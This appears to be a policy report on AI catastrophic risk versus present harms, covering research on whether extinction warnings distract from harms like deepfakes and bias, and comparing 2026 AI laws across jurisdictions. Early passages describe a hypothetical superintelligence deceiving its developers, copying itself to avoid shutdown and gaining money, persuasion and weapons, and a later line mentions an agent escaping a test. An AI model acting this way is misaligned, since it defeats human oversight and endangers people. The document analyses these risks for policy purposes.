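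Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists are nearly useless. Such a system could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it and hack into weapons nobody had given it. It would expect an attempt to switch it off and could store copies of itself elsewhere first.

Much of this follows from defining a superintelligence as better than people at almost everything. Even a system that plans brilliantly would need people to repair power stations and run chip factories until robots could do so, which might give people months or years to respond. That time would help only if they knew there was a problem, and a system that can deceive its developers might hide it.

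The checkpoint before anyone builds such a system is more promising, but people would have to recognize that the next model is dangerous and agree not to build it. Developers cannot fully predict a model's abilities before they train it, and competition gives them a reason to play down what they find. Swoboda and colleagues add that the 2023 call for a pause failed even though much less money was at stake.

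The number of checkpoints matters less than whether they fail together. If each of ten checkpoints has an even chance of stopping the danger, independently of the others, all ten will fail only about once in 1,000 times. But if they all depend on whether companies and governments ignore warnings under competitive pressure, ten checkpoints are no better than one, and the chance of failure is one in two.

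The objection is most useful as advice about what a law should do. To use a checkpoint, officials need information about the danger and the power to act on it, such as the power to suspend a model. Incident reports and outside testing provide some of that information. Checkpoints for superintelligence would do little to stop someone from using an ordinary model to help make a biological weapon.

### A catastrophe that builds up

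Pinker and Schmidt respond to one scenario, in which a single very powerful system causes a sudden disaster. Kasirzadeh calls this a "decisive" existential risk and contrasts it with an "accumulative" one. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms from many AI systems gradually weaken the institutions people depend on. Eventually an event that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

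Her example is set in 2040 and does not require superintelligence. Deepfakes have made people distrust almost everything they read or see. Household devices are easy to hack, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets crash and riots break out. People no longer believe official information, so governments struggle to restore order or cooperate with one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

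Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is far more connected, and cites the Covid-19 pandemic as a local crisis that quickly disrupted the whole world. The pandemic does show how far a shock can spread, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent. Her scenario is more convincing as a route to a catastrophe that kills millions than to extinction.

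Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh thinks the complexity is realistic and that researchers could use computer simulations to look for warning signs. Until they do, the probability of an accumulative catastrophe is even harder to estimate than that of a decisive one, because accumulative catastrophes have many more possible causes and no single AI ability to test for.

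The two kinds of catastrophe call for different laws. To guard against a decisive catastrophe, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI, with international monitoring like that for nuclear weapons. To guard against an accumulative one, she wants many regulators to watch their own sectors and share what they find, as financial supervisors do when they look for weaknesses that could bring down several banks at once. She would combine both approaches.

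If she is right, some present harms are early parts of a catastrophic risk, and a government that reduces them is also addressing that risk. The "single incident" wording of the American state laws excludes such harms, while the EU's broader concept of systemic risk can more easily include them.

Some present harms are much more closely connected to catastrophic risks than others. Fraud that makes people distrust every message from their bank, or weak security in a power grid, could plausibly make a later crisis worse. The case for banning nudification apps rests on the terrible harm they do to the women in the pictures, since the apps probably have little effect on whether society could survive a blackout.

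## Whether warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms

Work on catastrophic risks and work on present harms could compete for the same hearings, staff and money. Critics of the warnings think this is already happening.

*Nature*'s editors argued in a June 2023 editorial, excerpted in AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, that warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms. They wrote that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to develop it, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They also thought that doomsday talk let "a homogeneous group of company executives and technologists" dominate the conversation. A UK House of Lords committee later said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, according to *How could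 the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. It did not rule out catastrophic risks, however.

Gebru repeated the argument in September 2026. MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA es una cortina* reports her view that politicians act on company press releases without consulting expert mathematicians, and that Bernie Sanders introduces bills sooner and sooner after technical announcements. She thinks this haste produces badly written laws. Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence is a fair example, because it may already cover products on sale. But a badly written bill on superintelligence hurts deepfake victims only if it takes time away from a bill that would help them.

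### The argument step by step

Swoboda and colleagues turned these criticisms into an explicit argument so that they could test it. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so his employer has a stake in the answer. The argument starts from the premise that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
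- Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation.
- AI companies steer public discussion toward future risks.
- Political leaders concentrate their bills on AI that does not exist yet.

The other premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happens, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

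Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation, because its success could have caused both the investment and the alarm. They add that more money could also pay for work on present harms. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* gives a newer reason to doubt that warnings help companies raise money. In September 2026, politicians were responding to the warnings with calls for hearings and pauses while OpenAI and Anthropic needed to grow quickly and were preparing to sell shares. This doesn't address *Nature*'s worry about competition between countries. President Trump's "whoever wins AI, wins" expresses the attitude the editors feared, although he might well have said it without any warnings.

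Swoboda and colleagues respond to the objection that executives dominate the debate by noting that academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the 2023 extinction statement. Executives are prominent in policy debates in many industries because they have money and power. Tobacco and energy companies used that position to play down dangers, whereas a warning of extinction strengthens the case for regulation. This is a good answer about regulation but a weaker one about who gets heard. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complained in October 2026 that people had accepted the warnings of Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger because the two men build the technology, while critics such as Bender were ignored or labelled "sceptics." Adding more computer scientists to a list of executives does not address that complaint.

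Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that companies steer discussion toward the future. They mention that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, publicly called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" in 2024. One example is weak evidence, and by September 2026 the heads of several AI companies were talking openly about future dangers. Later events better support their view that stressing future dangers would be a risky way for a company to avoid regulation, since it would make policymakers more worried. The nonprofits suing to halt frontier development now cite company leaders' warnings as evidence.

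Swoboda and colleagues point out that Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic harm. He has since signed SB 53, which also addresses catastrophic risk, so the example is now weaker evidence that political leaders have not been distracted from present harms.

Even if all four effects are real, they distract from present harms only if attention is limited. Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that it is, because people and institutions can attend to only so much and take cues from one another about what matters. But limited attention does not mean that present harms of AI are what gets neglected. Suppose a legislative committee has 20 hearing days a year and spends five of them on superintelligence. Those hearings distract from a present harm of AI only if the committee would otherwise have spent the days on one, such as deepfakes.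 It might instead have spent them on broadband subsidies, or worry about AI might have led it to add hearings.

Swoboda and colleagues concede that "some" distraction is possible. For example, a developer can clean its training data to make a model less biased, but someone worried about losing control of AI may think that work useless. Money spent on it would then address bias but not the risk of losing control.

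### What alarming headlines do to other worries

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the simplest version of the claim, that people who read about extinction worry less about AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

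One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another group read about AI's present dangers, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. To keep the style uniform, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to resemble those of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years and how significant their impact would be.

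The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. This is how they changed the ratings of present harms (a dash means that Hoes and Gilardi report no result):

| Rating of present harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (5-point scale) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them (10-point scale) | – | – | +0.14 |
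| Likelihood within ten years (10-point scale) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Significance of the impact (10-point scale) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, but only the +0.18 is clearly more than chance. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their results for the number of tests because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of those would pass the usual 5% test by luck even if none were true. After the adjustment, the drop of 0.42 in May just misses the 5% threshold (P = 0.051).

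That drop is the only result that fits the distraction argument, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. The June figures imply a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the same effect, so a drop as large as May's is unlikely, at least among Americans. The article's title is still a little stronger than its results. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

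A larger limitation is that participants can give both extinction and deepfakes a nine, while a regulator with one free investigator has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as humanlike, accepts the experiments as evidence that the warnings do not distract individuals. It leaves open whether they affect institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

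Arvind Narayanan had once accepted the distraction argument, but when the study appeared he said he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He had worried about both public opinion and the groups that lobby governments, and he thought neither worry had come true. In his view, people working on catastrophic risks and people working on present harms had often benefited from each other's efforts since President Biden's 2023 order, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

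### Which messages move people to act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, campaigners who take the risk of extinction seriously, wanted to know how to mobilize the public. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person completed 15 rounds, picking the most and least compelling of four random messages in each round.

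Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk did worst overall. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The method ranks messages against one another, so it cannot show whether even the best one would persuade anybody to sign a petition. Each theme had only three messages, a small sample of what someone could say about it. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and better-written messages about extinction might have scored higher. The test took place nine months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

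Still, if warnings of extinction have little effect on the public, they are probably not distracting people much from present harms. Search data also suggest this. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley Park summit, and rose only in late August 2025, when the press was reporting on suicides linked to chatbots.

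But public opinion may not show whether the warnings distract from present harms. In surveys in five countries, people ranked AI below problems such as war and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that when the public cares little about an issue, officials and organized interests mostly decide the policy. The warnings could therefore change what a few hundred insiders work on without changing public opinion.

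### Searches, grants and a summit in 2023

In 2023, Erich Grunewald looked for signs that the warnings of catastrophe that spring had drawn attention or money away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues cite his findings. Grunewald worked in AI governance and described himself as closer to the people who warn of catastrophe.

He used Google data to estimate how searches for other topics changed with searches about existential risk, after allowing for general interest in AI. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of their typical variation, searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, Joy Buolamwini's organization, rose by 0.3 standard deviations. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Bender, Whittaker and Narayanan also gained Twitter followers faster around the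 time of the warnings.

Grants to organizations that work on present harms grew. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League about $114,000 a year under a 2021 grant and about $443,000 a year under an August 2023 grant. Its grants to DAIR, Gebru's research institute, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

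The Bletchley Park summit is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. Grunewald thought this was partly because an international meeting naturally concentrates on global dangers.

He admitted that each kind of evidence was weak by itself. The data cover only a few months after the warnings, and a foundation can take longer than that to change its priorities. Growth also doesn't rule out distraction, because no one knows how much Ford would have given if nobody had mentioned extinction.

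### Two research fields that rarely meet

Researchers who study catastrophic risks usually call their field AI safety, and those who study bias, privacy and similar harms usually call theirs AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers on these subjects from 12 conferences. Among people who had written at least two of the papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. Removing the 400 best-connected authors from the data raised the share of collaborations within one field to 90.7%.

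But just over half of these repeat authors had worked on both subjects, judging by the keywords in their papers. This suggests that researchers are divided more by whom they work with than by what they study.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had an AI model score 3,536 papers on AI ethics and AI safety for how far they engaged with the other field, and checked a sample of the scores themselves. They found that 95.4% did not engage with it in any depth. Only 32 papers attacked the other field's way of seeing the problem, and ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to do so. Fifty-nine papers tried to combine the two views. Researchers in both fields worry about models that nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance.

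Research on catastrophic risks distracts from research on present harms if it grows at the other field's expense. The separation between the two fields is not evidence of this, since chemists and historians also rarely write papers together, and nobody thinks that chemistry distracts from history.

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used AI models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, which slightly increased their share of a rapidly growing total, though safety papers overtook them in 2025. Ethics research may still have grown more slowly than it would have without the rise in safety research, but the counts cannot show whether it did.

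Little of this safety research is directly about catastrophe. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 28 were mainly about biological risks, tests for dangerous capabilities, deceptive models or ways to control them. Most of the rest were about understanding how models work, attacking them to find weaknesses or training them to behave as intended, work that can also help with present harms.

### Whose harm counts as a safety problem

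Silva and Oduro mainly argue that the prevailing definition of AI safety leaves out racial harm. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race in their abstracts, and none names Black communities. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this result is partly due to the definition of safety they used. They took it from the field's research agendas and frontier developers' frameworks, and under it most work on racial bias counts as ethics.

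They therefore also checked the vocabulary of all 254 papers that focused on race, in any field. Only three described racial harm in the language of safety. Some of the others had found that safety measures themselves caused harm. Filters for toxic language, for example, harm speakers of African American English. This finding is more serious than the missing keywords, because a developer could make its model "safer" by the usual tests while making it worse for some users.

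A narrow definition matters most when companies and governments build it into their procedures. Silva and Oduro point out that developers' safety frameworks usually set limits for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most set none for a model that systematically disadvantages Black people in housing or hiring, although Nvidia's and Cohere's frameworks cover discrimination. California requires large developers to publish a framework on catastrophic risk, so their testing teams have a legal reason to test for those risks first, and a team with a fixed budget may have to delay tests for bias.

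That would be the kind of distraction the critics describe, and no opinion survey would detect it. To find it, researchers would need staffing and spending records from companies, regulators and foundations from before and after the warnings. None of these researchers had such records.

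## How governments have divided their effort between the two

Few governments publish how many of their officials work on deepfakes and how many on biological weapons, so this section compares their laws, the deadlines they moved and the bills they dropped. The main binding rules as of early December 2026 are listed below.

| Jurisdiction | Present harms | Status | Catastrophic risk | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
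| EU | AI Act: labels, banned uses, high-risk systems | Labels and bans in force; high-risk rules postponed to 2027 and 2028 | AI Act: duties for models with systemic risk | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
| US federal government | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Fully in force since May 2026 | None | FRONTIER Act in House committee |
| US states | Laws on chatbots, deepfakes and automated decisions, varying by state | Many in force; Colorado's starts January 1, 2027 | California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | California's in force; the others start January 1, 2027 |
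| UK | Online Safety Act | In force | None | Promised bill never introduced |
| China | Interim Measures for generative AI; labelling rules | In force | None specific to it | Guidance only |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act: labels, high-impact AI | In force, with no penalties before 2027 | AI Basic Act: safety duties for high-performance AI | In force, but no model met the test in January 2026 |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act | In force, without penalties | None | Guidance only |
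| India | Rules for online platforms, amended in February 2026 | In force | None | Guidance only |

Every jurisdiction has some binding rule on present harms, while only the EU, South Korea and three American states have one aimed at catastrophe. Japan's law mainly commits the government to promoting AI. It lets officials investigate harmful uses and give advice, but not issue fines. India has put off a general AI law but requires platforms to label synthetic media. China's AI Security Governance Framework 2.0 warns about losing control of AI, but it is guidance rather than law. The News International's *South Korea passes world's first comprehensive AI law, reshaping global regulation* incorrectly lists it among the country's laws.

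Rules on present harms suffered setbacks in 2026, when legislators in the European Union and Colorado delayed or weakened two of the most ambitious laws on biased software. The table doesn't show the extent of these setbacks.

### Why the EU delayed its high-risk rules

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are its main protection against biased software for hiring, lending and welfare decisions. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the AI Omnibus, the package of amendments in force since July, postponed them by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. It also postponed the rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, by 12 months, to August 2, 2028, as The Brussels Times reported. The duties for the most capable models became enforceable on schedule, and the Omnibus added the ban on nudification systems.

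The Commission's main reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. The Act requires a company to make its hiring software suitably accurate and to check its data for bias, but it doesn't specify how accurate the software must be or how to check the data. European standards bodies were supposed to supply those details, and a company that follows their standards is presumed to comply. Without them, thousands of companies would have had to guess. Several member states had also been slow to name the authorities that would carry out inspections.

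The rules for the most capable models had fewer of these problems. Their code of practice, which serves much the same purpose as a standard, was ready in July 2025. The rules bind only a handful of developers, and a single office in Brussels supervises them all. The nudification ban didn't need an elaborate standard either, and the Grok scandal broke when the package was already before legislators.

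Business pressure mattered too. European companies and governments had complained for years that regulation was holding back the economy. The high-risk rules affect far more European businesses than the frontier rules do, because most frontier developers are American or Chinese.

None of this suggests that fear of catastrophe pushed present harms aside, since legislators also added a ban on nudification systems. But the delay still hurts the people the high-risk rules are meant to protect. A rejected job applicant can use the GDPR and discrimination law in the meantime, though she will usually have to suspect a problem first. The delay will also have a lasting effect, because the Act mostly exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. Companies now have 16 more months to sell hiring tools that may never have to meet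 the rules.

### Washington's attempts to override state laws

Preemption is a federal rule that stops states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. Technology companies want it because they would rather follow one federal law than a different law in each state. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the group estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the group's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

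On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

President Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. His Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, had the Justice Department set up a task force solely to challenge those laws in court. The order also denies some federal broadband money to any state whose AI laws are "onerous." But a president cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. Congress has not passed a general AI statute.

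In July 2026 the FTC tried a related theory, voting 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal law would override a statute like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. By the end of November, neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had produced a court ruling. The threat of losing money or being sued may influence state legislatures whatever the courts eventually decide.

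### Which state laws would survive

Congress can override state laws, and two House texts from 2026 would do so. One is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on June 4. Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the draft would override state laws on how developers build models. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. States could still regulate how people use AI and apply their general privacy, consumer protection and civil rights laws.

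The FRONTIER Act, which the same two representatives introduced in July, is narrower. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing substantive new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It exempts generally applicable law, rules for deployers and users, protections for minors, and rules on what states buy.

| State law | June discussion draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
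|---|---|---|
| General consumer protection laws, like those Virginia and Oregon are using over Grok | Survive | Survive |
| California's and New York's laws on companion chatbots | Survive as rules on use | Survive as rules for deployers; protections for minors have their own exemption |
| Minnesota's law on nudification tools | Probably survives, though a developer could dispute parts of it | Survives, as it is outside the three areas |
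| Colorado's law on automated decisions | Deployers' duties survive; developers' duties are at risk | Deployers' duties survive; developers' duty to disclose known risks might not |
| California's AB 2013, on summaries of training data | Overridden | Probably survives |
| California's SB 942, on watermarks | Partly overridden | Probably survives |
| Frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois | Replaced by federal rules | No state duties on developers in the three areas |

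Trahan's office named AB 2013, SB 942 and the frontier laws as targets of the June draft. The other entries are based on the wording of the two texts, which a court might read differently. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive the FRONTIER Act, because they fall outside the three areas.

Most state laws on present harms would therefore survive either text. The main uncertainty is what the word "developer" covers. A company such as OpenAI both trains a model and runs the chatbot built on it, so its lawyers could argue that a rule on chatbots regulates development. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would "weaponize such a provision in court."

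After the election, Trahan changed her approach. Her summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, released on November 19, calls for a federal floor that would override weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in place. The full text was still unpublished ten days later, and it will need to define "more protective." For example, federal law might require yearly audits and allow 15 days for an incident report, while a state required no audits but demanded reports within 72 hours. A court that compared the laws provision by provision would keep the state's deadline, but one that compared them as a whole might not.

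Some state politicians want to split the work instead. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, told a Washington panel on December 1 that states should keep responsibility for children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He opposed the three-year freeze, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group, replied that state rules can place conflicting demands on companies. Some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

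Fiefia's division suits the two dangers fairly well. A state can sue a company that defrauds its residents, but it can do little about a pathogen made in another state. For now, though, the division would take catastrophic risk away from the state legislatures that have passed the only American laws on it and leave it to Congress, which has passed none.

### What the November elections changed

The Democrats' victory made broad preemption much less likely. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author, who had not agreed to her changes by the end of November. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors.

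Democrats also gained six governorships, which gave them 30, and took full control of six more state governments. Attorney general's offices changed hands in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Companies can therefore expect more state laws and lawsuits while Congress negotiates.

More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice, but responsibility for AI legislation in the House is spread across many committees. The Great American AI Act covered so many subjects that as many as eight committees would have had to handle it, so it was split into separate bills. Eleven of them cleared the House Science Committee in the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their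 own committees' jurisdiction.

### Colorado's retreat on discrimination

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in May 2024. The law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems, but it never took effect. Legislators delayed it from February 1 to June 30, 2026, and on May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that applies to decisions from January 1, 2027.

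Colorado's new law covers software that materially influences decisions about jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance, health care and public services, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*. Suppose a bank's software helps to reject a woman's loan application on March 1, 2027. The bank must have told her that it uses such software, though a prominent public notice is enough. By March 31 it must explain in plain language what the decision was and what part the software played. She can then correct wrong data and, to the extent commercially reasonable, ask for a review by a trained person with the authority to reverse the decision.

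The new law omits the duty of care, the yearly impact assessment and the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). Colorado has thus given people more information about their own cases while requiring companies to do less to find patterns of discrimination. If a bank's software turns down 30% of qualified women and 20% of equally qualified men, each rejected woman will get an explanation but won't be able to see the pattern from it. The attorney general could still investigate under ordinary discrimination law, but would have less information to start from.

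The legislature replaced the old law mainly because of concerns about its effect on business. Lisa Frizell, the minority leader in the state senate, told CBS News that the law had a "chilling effect" on attracting technology companies and had driven some away. Polis had similar doubts almost from the start, according to Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado's Repeal And Replacement*. Musk's xAI and the Justice Department had also sued over the old law, but the legislature replaced it before any court ruled. Enforcement of the new law may also start late, because a federal court, at the request of both sides, has barred the attorney general from bringing cases for a set period.

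Colorado's legislators gave up the stronger protections for the sake of investment, as the EU partly did, rather than to work on catastrophic risk. A campaigner who blames talk of extinction for such losses is opposing the wrong people.

### One statute for both dangers in South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act covers both present harms and catastrophic risks in one statute. The National Assembly passed it in December 2024, and it took effect on January 22, 2026. It also pays for research, data centers and help for startups, and the government describes growth as the Act's main purpose.

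Under the Act, companies that offer generative AI must tell users about it and clearly label output that people could mistake for real. Operators of "high-impact" AI in fields such as energy, transport and finance must ensure human supervision. Developers of "high-performance" AI have safety duties if their model took at least 10^26 operations to train and meets two further conditions.

When the Act took effect, only the first part seemed to apply to anyone. According to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, the government believed that no model anywhere was high-performance and that no domestic service was high-impact, a term it reserved for fully automated systems. Officials also promised at least a year without investigations or penalties. After that, a company that ignores an order to correct a violation can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,300). That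 is 0.003% of annual revenue for a company with sales of a trillion won, the level at which a foreign company must appoint a Korean representative.

Deepfakes had given legislators a strong reason to act. Of the 3,411 online sexual crimes that Korean police recorded between November 2024 and October 2025, 35.2% (about 1,200) involved deepfakes. But the Act places its duties on companies that provide AI services, not the people who use them, so it does little about someone who makes a deepfake of a classmate. Cho (2026) points out in *Could you be fined for AI content?* that the Act also has no provisions specifically to protect minors. Other Korean laws punish people who make sexual deepfakes.

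Amendments to South Korea's AI Basic Act that took effect in July 2026 require public bodies to consider AI products first when buying, and provide support for people who have trouble using AI. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reports that the National Assembly was working on more bills to promote the industry, while companies were still concerned about the criteria for high-impact AI. South Korea shows that a legislature can address present harms and catastrophic risks in one law without trading one off against the other, though this was possible partly because the law requires very little on either.

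### Britain's missing bill

In July 2024, Britain's new Labour government promised to seek legislation placing requirements on developers of "the most powerful artificial intelligence models." According to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*, ministers were supposed to have a draft ready by the end of that year and later promised a consultation, but neither appeared. Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) noted that the government's program for the session that opened in May 2026 again contained no AI bill.

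As of early December 2026, the government has neither introduced such a bill nor set a date for one. At the Labour conference that autumn, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill." He argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the data centers and energy to build it and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model there. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quotes the lawyer John Buyers, who thought Narayan was overstating the law. Training on unlicensed material exposes a developer to lawsuits from copyright owners, which is different from a ban. Narayan's argument also does not address the main danger to Britain, since a model trained in California can attack a British hospital without infringing any British copyright.

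Members of Parliament have pushed for legislation. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, but bills without government support rarely pass, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a cross-party report published on November 18, lists ten gaps in British law. They include the AI Security Institute's lack of legal access to models and the absence of any duty to report incidents or any power to halt a dangerous deployment. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from the institute, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

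Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs on November 30 that humans must always keep control of AI. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The budget had already added £500 million for testing frontier models, for cyber defenses and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. He also plans to seek an international agreement when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) does not mention a frontier AI bill.

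On October 19, British ministers added a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was still before Parliament, to help the government learn how AI incidents happen. Commentators disagree about how strong it is. Miller, in *Cyber security*, thinks it is too weak, because it covers incidents caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent but leaves the reporting of near misses voluntary. When an MP asked for an example of an incident it would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thinks it is alarmingly strong, because a foreign developer could count as a critical supplier to a British energy company and have to submit to inspections and tests. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that ministers will write the detailed rules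 later, so the clause could turn out weak or strong.

Britain has a strong law on one group of present harms, the Online Safety Act. Ministers have left frontier models alone, but not in order to concentrate on deepfakes. The last major parliamentary fight over AI was about copyright, and the government has preferred to encourage adoption, including through controlled trials of new products.

### Countries that build no frontier models

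Iluobe and Selvan's *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) examines how African governments rank the two dangers. It covers 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from 2023 to 2026, along with the AI strategies of 13 countries and the African Union, and rates each for its emphasis on development and its emphasis on safety.

All 14 strategies strongly emphasized development. On safety, Iluobe and Selvan rated Nigeria's and Morocco's strategies high and six others low, including Egypt's and Senegal's. The risks governments discussed were overwhelmingly near-term ones, such as disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs. They paid little attention to what the study calls structural risks, which include AI systems with harmful goals but also the concentration of power in a few companies and dependence on foreign technology.

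One explanation is that a government short of money for hospitals treats AI safety as a luxury. Iluobe and Selvan accept this only in part, since disinformation and surveillance are already hurting people in Africa. Their other explanation is more persuasive. Near-term harms have identifiable victims and fit laws that governments already know how to write, while a national parliament can do little by itself about a model trained abroad.

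The ratings are the two researchers' judgments of public documents and don't measure what governments spend or enforce. The sample also leaves out most African countries, which have no AI strategy.

The priorities it found are mostly sensible. A compute threshold in Senegal would bind nobody, and South Korea's apparently bound nobody in January. But a government can still prepare for cyberattacks and epidemics, and it can ask for a say in rules that others are writing. Only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. Iluobe and Selvan cite research finding that safety tests designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African conditions, which is a problem for addressing present harms as much as catastrophic ones.

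### Tools that serve both aims

Incident reports, audits, liability and whistleblower protection can all work against both dangers if legislators define them broadly enough.

An office that collects incident reports can learn both about a chatbot that encouraged a suicide and about an agent that escaped from a test. The EU's code of practice comes close to covering both kinds of incident, since it includes deaths and violations of fundamental rights as well as security breaches. The high thresholds in California's SB 53 exclude most present harms.

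Audits could also address both present harms and catastrophic risks, since an auditor with access to a company's records can check for bias and weak security. Colorado dropped its yearly assessments of discrimination in May 2026, while Illinois adopted yearly audits for catastrophic risk in July.

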